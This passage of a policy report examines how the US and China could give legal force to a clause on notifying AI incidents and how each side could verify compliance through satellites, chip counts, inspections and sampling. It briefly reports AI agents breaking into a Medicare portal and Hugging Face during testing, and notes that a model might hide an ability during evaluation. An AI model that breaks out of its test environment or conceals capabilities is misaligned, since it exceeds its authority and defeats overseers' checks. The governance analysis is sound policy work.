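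Trade secrets are a more serious problem, especially when the recipient is China. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation to the owner of commercial data if it promises to keep the data secret and then discloses it. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information unless the law authorises them to. An official who sent Beijing too much detail about an OpenAI agent could therefore face prosecution. Leaving out weights, code and the method of entry reduces this risk, but the owner of a hacked system might consider even the fact of the break-in confidential.

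Congress solved a similar problem for medicines in 2012, when it let the Food and Drug Administration share some trade secrets from drug inspections with foreign governments that the agency certifies as able to protect them. Few members of Congress would vote to certify China this way, but Congress might permit sharing a short list of facts that contains no trade secrets.

Companies would have their best chance in court if the president relied on an old statute. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also rejected tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers statute that never mentions them. A laboratory could similarly argue that the Defense Production Act is about defence supplies, since it never mentions AI accidents. The government would answer that a demand for information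 is much milder than a tariff and that the Act grants that power in broad terms. No court ruled on Biden's use of that power, so the result is hard to predict. Export orders are harder to challenge, because Congress exempted most of them from the statute that companies normally use to sue agencies.

The Justice Department could also challenge the state laws by arguing that California is regulating the national economy. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs.

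### The notification clause in US law

The clause needs American law at five points.

| What has to happen | What exists now | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer reports to the federal office within 72 hours | State duties only | A federal statute, or a Defense Production Act order as a stopgap |
| A developer that conceals an incident pays a fine | State fines only | The same statute |
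| The office warns its Chinese counterpart within 24 hours | No public instruction to do so | A presidential directive |
| The office may pass on a company's information | Doubtful under the Trade Secrets Act | A sentence in the statute |
| American authorities do not use a Chinese notice to sanction or prosecute | Federal discretion only | A presidential directive, plus a statute to restrain states and private plaintiffs |

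The quickest route is for the president to act alone. He could sign an executive agreement with Xi, order developers to report under the Defense Production Act, and direct CISA to forward the facts. This might take a few months. But a laboratory could challenge the order in court, a successor could quickly revoke it, and each warning might need a presidential determination first.

An ordinary statute, alongside a non-binding memorandum with China, is the shortest route likely to last. A treaty would add international legal force, but it would need the votes of 67 senators and would still require a statute before anyone could be fined. Congress could start from the FRONTIER Act, expanding the definition of an incident to include break-ins that nobody ordered and allowing the receiving office to pass a fixed list of facts to a foreign counterpart. The second change may be harder to pass, since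 members would have to vote openly for telling China about American accidents. They could make it easier by limiting the permission to governments that send equivalent notices in return.

Congress could also close the channel. Since 2011, its annual spending laws have restricted bilateral work with China by NASA and the White House science office, and Congress could extend those restrictions to the incident office.

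A president can sign the memorandum, name the office and instruct its staff, but no federal law yet requires a laboratory to take the first step of contacting that office.

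## Giving a commitment legal force in China

China already has part of what American law lacks. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. But officials wrote that rule with the victims of attacks in mind, so it may not cover a developer whose AI agent breaks into someone else's system. No published rule requires a Chinese office to pass such a report to the US government.

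### Who approves an agreement

The Constitution lets the State Council conclude treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements". The president then ratifies those it approves. In *Chinese Foreign Relations Law* (2017), Congyan Cai calls the president more of a rubber stamp in this procedure. Xi Jinping's real influence over treaties comes from his leadership of the Communist Party.

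The Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, in force since 1990, requires the Standing Committee's approval for six kinds of agreement:

- political treaties, such as treaties of friendship or peace;
- agreements on territory and borders;
- agreements on judicial assistance and extradition;
- agreements that conflict with Chinese law;
- agreements whose parties have decided that they need ratification;
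- any others "subject to ratification", a catch-all.

A promise to warn Washington about AI incidents does not obviously belong on this list, but it might, because one paragraph of the illustrative notification clause bars both governments from using a notice as grounds for prosecution. Chinese police have a legal duty to open a case when they discover evidence of a crime, so that paragraph arguably conflicts with Chinese law.

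| Kind of text | Who approves it | Must China publish it? | How China leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or "important agreement" | The State Council, then the Standing Committee | Yes, in the Standing Committee's bulletin | Through the same approvals |
| Other agreement between the two governments | The State Council | Only as the State Council's own rules require | Through the same approval |
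| Agreement between single departments | The department, or the State Council if the matter is major or affects other departments | Only as the State Council's own rules require | Through the same approval |
| Non-binding memorandum | Outside the 1990 law | No | By ceasing to follow it |

An agreement between the CAC, which regulates public AI services, and its American counterpart would probably need the State Council's consent, because incident reports also concern the police and the industry ministry.

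China's rule on withdrawing from agreements is stricter than that of the United States, where a president can in practice withdraw alone. If China's Standing Committee has ratified an agreement, the 1990 law requires the committee's approval to withdraw. The two sides could therefore make ratification a requirement of an AI agreement. China would then have to publish the text, and its government could not legally withdraw without a vote. The vote would be a formality if the leadership wanted to leave, but it would be public.

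The Party becomes involved before the Standing Committee does. Under State Council measures in force since January 2023, departments must report treaties that touch vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). This requirement would surely cover an AI agreement with the United States. The measures also expand the list of treaties that need ratification to ten types and require departments' lawyers to check a draft against domestic law before signing. Local governments cannot conclude treaties without special authority, as China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* notes, so Shanghai could not make its own treaty with the United States, just as California could not make one with China.

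Practice is looser than these texts suggest. Congyan Cai points out that China concluded and ratified treaties from October 1987 to December 1990 with no law on how to do so. He adds that the State Council has approved many tax and investment agreements by itself, though he thinks they were important enough to need the Standing Committee's approval. The government invited public comments on a draft of the 2023 measures in March 2017. Nothing more happened for five years, and then the State Council issued the measures under a different title. Chang writes in *The Core of Observing the Conclusion of Treaties and Agreements* (2024) that the public still doesn't know how the draft became the final text. American negotiators therefore shouldn't plan around a Chinese AI rule that they hear is "in drafting."

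A non-binding memorandum avoids all this. Geopolitechs, writing after the Geneva talks, favoured starting AI governance with such soft law. Its model was the United Nations principles on business and human rights, which are not binding, though many countries later wrote parts of them into national law. A memorandum is probably the better choice for two governments that want quick results, provided that China also adopts a domestic rule.

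### Why ratification alone might not bind a developer

The Chinese Constitution does not specify whether a treaty outranks an ordinary statute. Zhao Jianwen (2010), in *The Status of International Treaties in China's Legal System*, argued that treaties should rank below the Constitution and above statutes. He based this partly on dozens of statutes that expressly require authorities to apply treaties, but accepted that neither scholars nor legislators had settled the general question.

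The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 settled how treaties rank against the Constitution, but not how they rank against other Chinese laws. Under Article 30, treaties may not contravene the Constitution. The legislature's Constitution Office, which reviewed the draft, noted that no Chinese law had stated this before. It also reported that nobody had yet found a conflict with the Constitution in more than 500 multilateral conventions and 20,000 bilateral treaties.

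Whether a treaty prevails over Chinese laws that rank below the Constitution depends on the subject. The Civil Procedure Law gives treaties priority in lawsuits with a foreign element. A 1986 civil law had a similar clause, but the Civil Code that replaced it in 2021 does not. In December 2023 the Supreme People's Court restored this priority in foreign-related civil and commercial cases (China Justice Observer, 2024). China Justice Observer's *How Chinese Courts Apply International Human Rights Treaties?* (2021) found that judges disagreed about whether they could apply human rights treaties at all.

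The 2023 interpretation covers commercial disputes, so it wouldn't help a regulator that fines a developer for hiding an incident. The Cybersecurity Law also has no clause that gives treaties priority. The closest precedent is probably the treatment of the World Trade Organization agreements. In 2002 the Supreme People's Court told judges hearing trade cases against the government to apply Chinese law, and to use the WTO agreements only to choose between two reasonable readings of it. If a treaty with the United States included the words "every developer shall report", Chinese courts would probably treat them much as American courts would after *Medellín*, as a promise that still needed a domestic rule.

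Such a rule is easier to make in China than in the United States, because the State Council can issue a binding regulation without a vote in the legislature. It issued one in December 1995 that required companies handling certain chemicals to report their data to the government, more than a year before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress passed the American law with the same purpose a year after the United States ratified the convention.

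The Foreign Relations Law also contains an escape clause. Article 30 commits China to fulfil its treaties in good faith, but Article 31 says that applying a treaty "shall not undermine" sovereignty, national security or public interests, according to the translation published by Xinhua (*The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). A Chinese agency could cite Article 31 as its reason for withholding an embarrassing notice, even though this would be no defence under international law. Negotiators could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance which facts a notice contains and confirming that sending them harms neither side's security.

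### What binds a developer now

The CAC's main tool is its control over public chatbots and similar services. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must assess the service's security and file it with the CAC if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The Asia Society calls the filing system the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services.

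The measures exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public. OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal and attacked Hugging Face during internal training or testing, so a Chinese company in the same position might not yet have filed anything. The assessment would also have missed the danger, because the national standard that companies use for it does not cover whether a model can break out of a test environment. Most of the 31 risks it lists concern content, such as material that undermines state power or discriminates against a group.

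That standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is officially only a recommendation, as the "T" in its number indicates. But it is close to compulsory, because a company that ignores it will struggle to complete the filing. Chinese technical documents often gain force this way. The CAC could use the same method again by adding tests for dangerous abilities to the assessment.

According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts thought in 2024 that China was ahead in regulating AI, because watermarking, lawful training data and safety evaluation were already legal duties for Chinese companies while the United States relied on voluntary commitments. That contrast still largely holds at the US federal level, but most of the Chinese duties have little to do with loss of control.

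The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new Article 20 commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, develop ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight, but it gives developers no new duty. The amended penalties matter more, since a company that neglects its security duties can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are especially serious.

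The reporting deadlines are in the CAC's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, in force since 1 November 2025. They apply to incidents that the CAC classes as "relatively major" or worse. An incident that causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or leaks the personal data of more than a million people would count.

| Who has the incident | First report | If the incident is "major" or worse |
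|---|---|---|
| An operator of critical infrastructure | To its sector's regulator and the police, within 1 hour | The regulator tells the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| A central Party or government body, or an organisation it manages | To its own cyberspace office, within 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
| Any other network operator | To the provincial cyberspace office, within 4 hours | The provincial office tells the CAC within 1 hour |

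An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can report the basic facts first, but it must submit a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. Operators that hide an incident face heavier penalties, while those that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may escape punishment.

These deadlines are far shorter than the 72 hours in the illustrative clause, but they don't clearly cover the same events. Suppose a Beijing company's agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal. The company's own network would have worked normally and nobody in China would have lost money or data, so the company could plausibly conclude that it had nothing to report. American law has a similar gap, since the federal rule that CISA is preparing also puts the duty to report on victims.

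The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, comes closer to the clause's subject. It sorts risks into flaws in the technology itself, dangers from its use, and wider effects on society. The risks it covers include loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks. It grades them by how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it, and suggests technical and organisational precautions. The framework is guidance, so no regulator can fine a developer merely for ignoring it. Its definitions could still save negotiators time, because Chinese agencies have already accepted them.

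A general AI law could provide a firmer basis, but none seems to have passed by early December 2026. The State Council planned to send the legislature an AI bill in 2023 and again in 2024, then dropped it from its plan for 2025. The Cybersecurity Law gained its short AI article in October 2025. An incident-reporting commitment doesn't require a general AI law, because the Cybersecurity Law already lets regulators specify which incidents companies must report.

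### How the Party can make or drop a rule

Formal law explains only part of how Chinese agencies behave. The CAC is both a state regulator and the office of the Party commission that supervises it, with the same staff under two names. If the Party leadership decides that developers must report runaway agents, the CAC can summon the main companies and instruct them to do so the same week. The companies would almost certainly comply, because they need the CAC's approval for their products.

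In July 2021 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued an instruction that barred companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit. The legislature had passed no law on the matter. An American president could not impose such a ban on an industry by memorandum. Within months, the largest firms had closed those businesses, and their shareholders had lost tens of billions of dollars.

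In 1987, Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, said the greatest advantage of the socialist system was that when the central leadership makes a decision, "it is promptly implemented without interference from any other quarters". Congyan Cai, who quotes him, thought in 2017 that this description still largely applied. On this reading, a promise from Xi could be worth more than one from Trump, because Xi would only have to convince his colleagues and instruct the agencies, while Trump would have to persuade Congress or stretch an old statute, and OpenAI could sue him.

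The same concentration of power makes promises easier to drop. Local authorities enforced strict Covid controls for almost three years, until the central government abandoned most of them on 7 December 2022. The government did not need a vote, and no court could delay the decision. The Party could withdraw an instruction to report AI incidents just as quickly, and if it had never published the instruction, the US government might not learn of the change.

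Outsiders have little recourse if this happens. Chinese companies can sue an agency over a specific decision, such as a fine, but courts must refuse cases about acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. Nobody can bring an administrative suit against the Party. An American official who suspected that the CAC had quietly stopped collecting reports could raise it only with other officials.

Quick orders also don't guarantee honest reports. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an electronic system for hospitals to report unusual infections directly to the national disease control centre. When a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local health officials wanted to approve cases first, and for crucial days hospitals did not enter them. Officials in Shanghai or Hangzhou could have the same motive to delay reports about a local AI laboratory, which may be a source of pride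 and tax revenue. The Asia Society thinks AI threat assessments from the CAC's system are likely to reach the top leadership quickly, because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, helps oversee it, but this would help only after a report had reached that system.

The optimistic reading seems right about companies, which have strong reasons to obey a regulator that can close their business. It is less convincing for the duty to warn Washington, because only the leadership can enforce that duty, and the leadership is also the most likely to want silence. A published rule would help with company compliance. The CAC could still ignore the rule, but companies could base their plans on it, and foreigners would at least notice if the CAC repealed it.

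### Why civilian rules stop at the barracks

The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, and the Data Security Law does the same for military data. The commission also handles international military exchanges under the Foreign Relations Law, and it can make regulations that bind only the armed forces. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) therefore cannot test a military targeting system or fine the unit that runs it.

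A company that sells AI to the army has to file its public chatbot, but the filing rule would not apply to a version it builds only for soldiers. If the military version broke into a foreign network, any report would go up the military chain of command.

The Shenzhen understanding on humans in military decisions would need an order from the Central Military Commission. Xi chairs the commission, so he could give the order in a day, but it publishes few of its operational rules. The United States might never see the order's text, whereas the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is online. The two militaries could narrow this difference by attaching the relevant sentence of each side's order to the memorandum they promised in September.

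### What Chinese law keeps from foreign governments

A Shanghai laboratory that found its AI agent inside an American hospital's network would take a serious legal risk by calling the FBI. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The fine can reach 1 million yuan, or 5 million if the consequences are serious. It is unclear whether CISA counts as a law enforcement body, because it protects networks but belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. Few Chinese lawyers would advise a client to give it data without approval.

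Article 36 also directs Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data under China's treaties and agreements, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A formal AI agreement could therefore give them a basis for handling the American office's requests about an attack in progress.

The State Secrets Law, which the Standing Committee revised in 2024, raises a different problem because it covers government agencies as well as companies. Secrets can include information about science and technology, economic development and foreign affairs. An agency needs approval under separate state rules before it gives a secret to foreigners. Details of an ordinary incident could become secret if the model had a military customer or if a break-in revealed a weakness in a state network. The revised law also makes agencies protect "work secrets", which are less sensitive but could cause harm if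 leaked.

The Counter-Espionage Law makes individuals cautious. Under its 2023 revision, espionage can include illegally giving foreign organisations any documents or data related to "national security and interests", even if they are unclassified. An engineer who emailed an American friend about an accident would struggle to know beforehand whether the email was legal. Under the Criminal Law, illegally supplying state secrets or intelligence abroad can bring a life sentence, or the death penalty if the harm is especially grave.

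A narrower 2021 rule bars people from giving information about undisclosed software vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The illustrative clause would mostly avoid this rule because it already leaves the method of entry out of the notice, but a notice that identified the unknown flaw the agent had used would fall under it.

These laws mainly forbid unapproved disclosure, so a channel between governments is more realistic than one between laboratories. The United States and China reached an agreement on inspections of company audits in 2022 despite similar secrecy rules. For AI incidents, the simplest method would be to approve a fixed list of facts for disclosure in advance, since a secrecy review of each incident would probably take longer than the 24 hours in the clause.

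### The notification clause in Chinese law

Suppose a Shanghai company is testing an AI agent that enters a hospital network in Ohio, and an engineer discovers the intrusion. Each step in reporting it to Washington needs a different approval.

1. The company tells the Shanghai cyberspace office by Thursday morning. The CAC would have to require this by extending its incident measures to developers whose systems enter other people's networks, including networks abroad. It could probably do so itself, after consulting the police and industry ministries. Without support from a higher law, a ministry's rule can normally set fines of only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), so the CAC should tie the duty to the Cybersecurity Law and its larger penalties. The wording also has to look Chinese. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports reciprocal incident reporting but warns that China would not accept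 compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. If both governments publish the same definition as their own rule, neither has adopted the other's.

2. The Shanghai office tells Beijing. Under the present measures it has one hour, but only for incidents that the CAC classes as major or worse, and a break-in that harmed nobody in China might not qualify. The CAC could fix this with a sentence in its grading guide that sends every unauthorised entry by an AI agent to the national office.

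3. Officials confirm that the notice contains no secrets. The national secrecy administration would have to approve the list of facts in advance, and the Ministry of State Security would expect to be consulted. They would probably insist on an exception for models with military uses. American agencies would want one too, so the agreement should state it openly and require the sender to say when it has left something out.

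4. CNCERT/CC, the emergency team under the CAC, sends the notice to CISA within 24 hours. The team has long exchanged information about ordinary hacks with foreign counterparts, so the task is familiar. The State Council would have to approve the agreement behind the channel, and the Party's Central Committee would have to hear of it first. Both should give CNCERT/CC standing permission to send routine notices. If an official has to ask a vice premier each time, a warning about a Saturday accident may wait until Monday.

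5. CNCERT/CC also protects notices that arrive from Washington. This is the hardest step to secure. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so CNCERT/CC could hardly refuse if the Ministry of State Security asked for a notice about an accident at OpenAI. The leadership could order the ministry not to ask, but the United States would have no means of confirming the order. The promise not to prosecute probably needs the Standing Committee's approval as well, unless the negotiators narrow it to a promise that neither side will use a notice as evidence against the people who supplied it.

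With Xi's support, Chinese agencies could complete the first four steps in a few months, perhaps before Congress had held a hearing on the American half. Beijing might then hesitate to put its half into effect, because Chinese companies would be reporting accidents to Washington while American companies still had no federal duty to report theirs. To address this, the agreement could require both domestic rules to take effect on the same day. The 1990 treaty law already allows something similar, in which an agreement enters into force only after each side has completed its own procedures and notified the other.

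## Checking compliance across the border

A year after the notification clause takes effect in both countries, Washington might have received no notices from Beijing. Perhaps no Chinese AI agent broke into anything. But a company in Hangzhou might have hidden an accident from the CAC, or CNCERT/CC might have received a report and not passed it on. Verification is how one side finds out which of these happened. The two governments could verify some commitments fairly well and others hardly at all.

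### What each side would have to observe

| Commitment | What a breach looks like | What outsiders can check | What needs access | What nobody can check reliably yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying incidents | A developer learns that its agent broke into a network, and no notice follows | The victim's record of the break-in | The developer's messages, which show when it knew | Break-ins that no victim noticed |
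| Testing before release | A developer skips a test or invents the results | The release date, and the abilities of a model that anyone can download | Test records, and a repeat of the test on a closed model | Whether the model hid an ability during the test |
| Limiting training | A training run exceeds the agreed number of operations | Large data centres and roughly how much power they use | What the chips in them computed | Small hidden clusters, and secret work in known data centres |
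| Keeping humans in military decisions | A machine attacks without the required approval | Almost nothing | Orders and software logs, which armies keep secret | The decision itself |

It is usually easier to prove that something happened than that it didn't. A developer can show that it ran a test by producing the results, but it would struggle to show that none of its chips ever trained a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides the harder task into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer did the work it declared, and that it did no other large-scale work in either a known or a hidden data centre.

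A government that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 10 per cent of hidden data centres, such a government would hide a data centre.

### Checks that need no permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts the methods by how much cooperation they require. Intelligence and satellite images require little or none, so each government can use them regardless of what the other has agreed to.

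Spies and intercepted messages could in principle reveal a breach of any commitment in the table, but the evidence is hard to use. If an informant in a Shanghai laboratory told the CIA about a concealed accident, Bessent could hardly describe it to He Lifeng without endangering the informant. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues also doubt that spying could give a government reliable, continuing knowledge of what a rival's data centres compute.

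Satellite images show where the large data centres are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, enough power for some 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

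Whether this is good enough depends on the limit the two countries choose. The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need for one training run, assuming that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. California's law and the FRONTIER Act apply from 10²⁶ operations. The strictest of the proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above 10²⁴ operations.

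| Number of H100s | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Would satellite images show the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours | Very probably, though the owner might hide it |
| 10,000 | 9½ months | 3 days | Probably, if the owner doesn't hide it |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days | Probably not |
| 100 | 79 years | 9½ months | No |

A cluster too small for satellites to reveal would take years to break the rule at the higher limit, but one that looks like a hotel could break it in a month at the lower limit. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a safe limit would have to fall over time, making satellites less useful. A developer could also spread one run over several small sites, and Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that this would lose little efficiency.

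Governments could also count chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Older chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Epoch's data, expect that further work would leave around a million chips unexplained worldwide, enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000. Chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei would need a separate count, and Beijing would have to open those factories to inspectors.

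### Checks inside a data centre

Inspectors visiting a data centre can count the chips and check their serial numbers, but they cannot tell by looking whether the chips are being used for an illegal training run or a weather forecast. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible today, but says they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. To learn what the chips did, inspectors would need to examine the computations.

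Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. During training, the developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code used between them. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, rerun those steps on chips that both sides trust, and see whether they got nearly the same model. Rounding errors can make two honest runs differ slightly, so inspectors would have to allow a small margin, and a developer could try to hide cheating within it. To detect work that the developer never declared, inspectors could also measure the electricity that the chips used. If the declared work accounted for only 70 per cent of it, they would have a reason to ask about the rest.

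Other devices could record samples of the data passing between machines, so that inspectors could check whether it fits the declared work. The chips themselves could also sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but they would have to trust chips that the other country might have designed or altered. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers working alone on small budgets have broken leading chipmakers' security features.

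Any of these methods could expose a company's secrets. One way to reduce this risk is "confidential computing", a feature of recent Nvidia chips that lets two parties inspect a program in advance and run it on private data, after which both see only the result. Harack (2026) describes in *AI Verification* how the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this. He thinks it is good enough for commercial models but that it "might be foolhardy" to rely on it against a determined American or Chinese attack. For more sensitive work, he suggests a neutral data centre that both countries guard. A developer would first give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of its data, which reveals nothing about the contents. Later it would bring the data to the neutral site, where the inspectors would use the fingerprint to check whether it had changed anything.

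Few of these proposals come with a budget. The estimates that exist are rough.

| Method | Readiness | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable soon, with uncertain results (Baker and colleagues) | Relatively cheap, with no figure |
| Visits by inspectors | Possible today (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) | Labour-intensive, with no figure |
| New devices outside the chips | Several technical problems unsolved (Baker and colleagues) | Perhaps only several months to design, build and install (Harack and colleagues), but millions of sensors for precise results (Baker and colleagues) |
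| New features inside the chips | Severe security problems (Baker and colleagues) | Several years (Harack and colleagues), and about $120 billion if 4 million H100s needed replacing (Baker and colleagues) |
| Rules on everything that data centres compute | Not verifiable today (Harack and colleagues) | Verifiable after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

The "several months" estimate needs the most caution. It covers fairly simple devices, and Harack and colleagues say elsewhere that the difficulty, cost and time of using them at scale are still open questions. The five-year estimate also depends on political will. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, likewise assumes that leaders are committed to preventing major risks, a commitment neither president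 has shown yet. Research funding was also small when Baker and colleagues wrote. They count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of monitoring devices.

Two kinds of promise look difficult to verify even with more money. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules for AI weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" degree today and a "limited" one after five years, because the weapons move around and no army wants a rival to examine its software. Limits on research are also hard to check, because a new training method may fit on a few pages. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that scientists need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor computing use and interview researchers. But it also predicts that AI will take over much of this research, which would leave fewer people to interview.

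### People who might talk

Building a frontier model still takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A company that wanted to hide a training run would need some of them to keep quiet, along with unnamed technicians and suppliers. An incident is easier to conceal. If an agent entered a hospital's network, for example, perhaps ten people would know.

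Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors meet employees regularly in private, ask them narrow questions and perhaps offer them a financial reward. But a Chinese engineer who took part could be prosecuted under secrecy and espionage laws, and an American who gave a laboratory's secrets to Chinese inspectors could be prosecuted for economic espionage. A safer plan would let employees answer a fixed list of questions from a joint office, and each government would promise in writing not to prosecute them for answering. Employees would have more reason to believe that promise in the United States, where they could ask a court to enforce it, than in China, where they would have to trust the same authorities that might be hiding an incident.

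### How many sites to visit

Inspectors can't visit every site, so they would have to choose. Suppose China declares 20 data centres and inspectors visit 5 at random. If one site is breaking the agreement, the chance that they visit it is 5 in 20, or 25 per cent. If two sites are, the chance of missing both is (15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 55 per cent, so the chance of visiting at least one is about 45 per cent.

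In general, for N sites of which b are in breach, k random visits find at least one with probability

1 − C(N − b, k) ÷ C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

The formula assumes that the list of 20 is complete, that the owner can't predict the choice or clean up before the visit, and that inspectors always recognise a breach. Any of these assumptions may be false. If inspectors notice only half of breaches, the 25 per cent chance falls to 12.5 per cent. If the illegal work happens at an undeclared twenty-first site, inspectors have no chance of finding it, however many visits they make to the listed sites.

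If the breach continues all year and inspectors draw five sites at random from all 20 each quarter, the chance of finding it rises from 25 per cent after one round to 68 per cent after four. To reach 90 per cent in a single round, they would have to visit 18 sites. A government may not need a figure that high. Even a 25 per cent chance of exposure could deter a rival that would lose a great deal if caught, though it would do little to deter one that thought a secret model could decide a war.

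### Getting inspectors into an American building

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter the private areas of a firm whose owner had turned them away. Such a warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because the agency needs no evidence of wrongdoing if it chose the business under a neutral plan. Picking data centres at random from a list should qualify as such a plan.

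Courts let inspectors enter a few closely regulated businesses, such as gun shops and mines, without a warrant. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat hotels this way, and AI laboratories are far less regulated than hotels. Sending foreign inspectors would probably not avoid the problem, since the US government would still be forcing the company to admit them.

Congress dealt with this for chemical plants in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague had to be able to visit American factories, and the Act set out how:

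- Officials ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason.
- After a refusal, a routine inspection needs an administrative warrant from a federal magistrate judge.
- A challenge inspection, which another country demands because it suspects cheating, needs a criminal warrant with probable cause.
- Once an inspection has legal authority, obstructing it is an offence.

The Act could serve as a model for AI, but its exemptions would cause problems. The president may refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security. When the Senate approved the convention, it also insisted that no sample leave the United States for analysis. Arms-control specialists objected that other countries could copy these exemptions. China would surely do so in an AI agreement, and it could then bar inspectors from any data centre that did any work for its army. Governments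 could reduce this problem by keeping military computing in separate buildings, and Harack and colleagues recommend not putting AI facilities beside sensitive equipment.

Chemical companies were also seriously worried about trade secrets. The Act lets them seek damages from the US government for harm that inspectors cause. The convention lets a site cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during some inspections. That works in a factory, where inspectors can still look at the pipes and take samples. In a data centre the evidence is on the computers, so logging them off would hide what the inspectors came to see. An AI inspection would need something like confidential computing instead.

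Export controls are another obstacle, because they can apply even when a foreigner only sees the technology inside the United States. A Chinese inspector could probably count server cabinets without a licence, but might need one to read the source code that runs the chips. The Commerce Department could write an exception, as it has for items that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons uses in its official inspections.

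### American export checks in China

American officials already visit private companies in China, though only with Beijing's help. When a Chinese company buys controlled American goods, the Commerce Department may send an officer to confirm that the buyer exists and that the goods are where they should be. Under a 2004 understanding, the department sends its request to China's Commerce Ministry, which arranges the visit, so the company knows the officer is coming. The ministry also sends its own people along.

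The ministry could block a check by not arranging it, and by 2022 many requests had gone unanswered. On 7 October that year, the US Commerce Department announced that it would put a company on its Unverified List if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days. Being on the list makes it harder for a company to buy from American suppliers. After another 60 days without a check, the department would start moving the company to the much harsher Entity List. It also put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that day.

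The Chinese ministry soon began arranging more visits. In December the department took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after successful checks, and removed another 27 in August 2023. Russia kept blocking checks, and the department moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List.

The threat seems to have worked because it hurt companies that wanted American goods, which gave them good reason to press their own ministry for a visit. It would work less well on a Chinese laboratory that uses Huawei chips and buys nothing important from the United States. The checks are also mostly one-way. Beijing would want visits in return under an AI agreement, and could use its export licences for rare earths to press for them.

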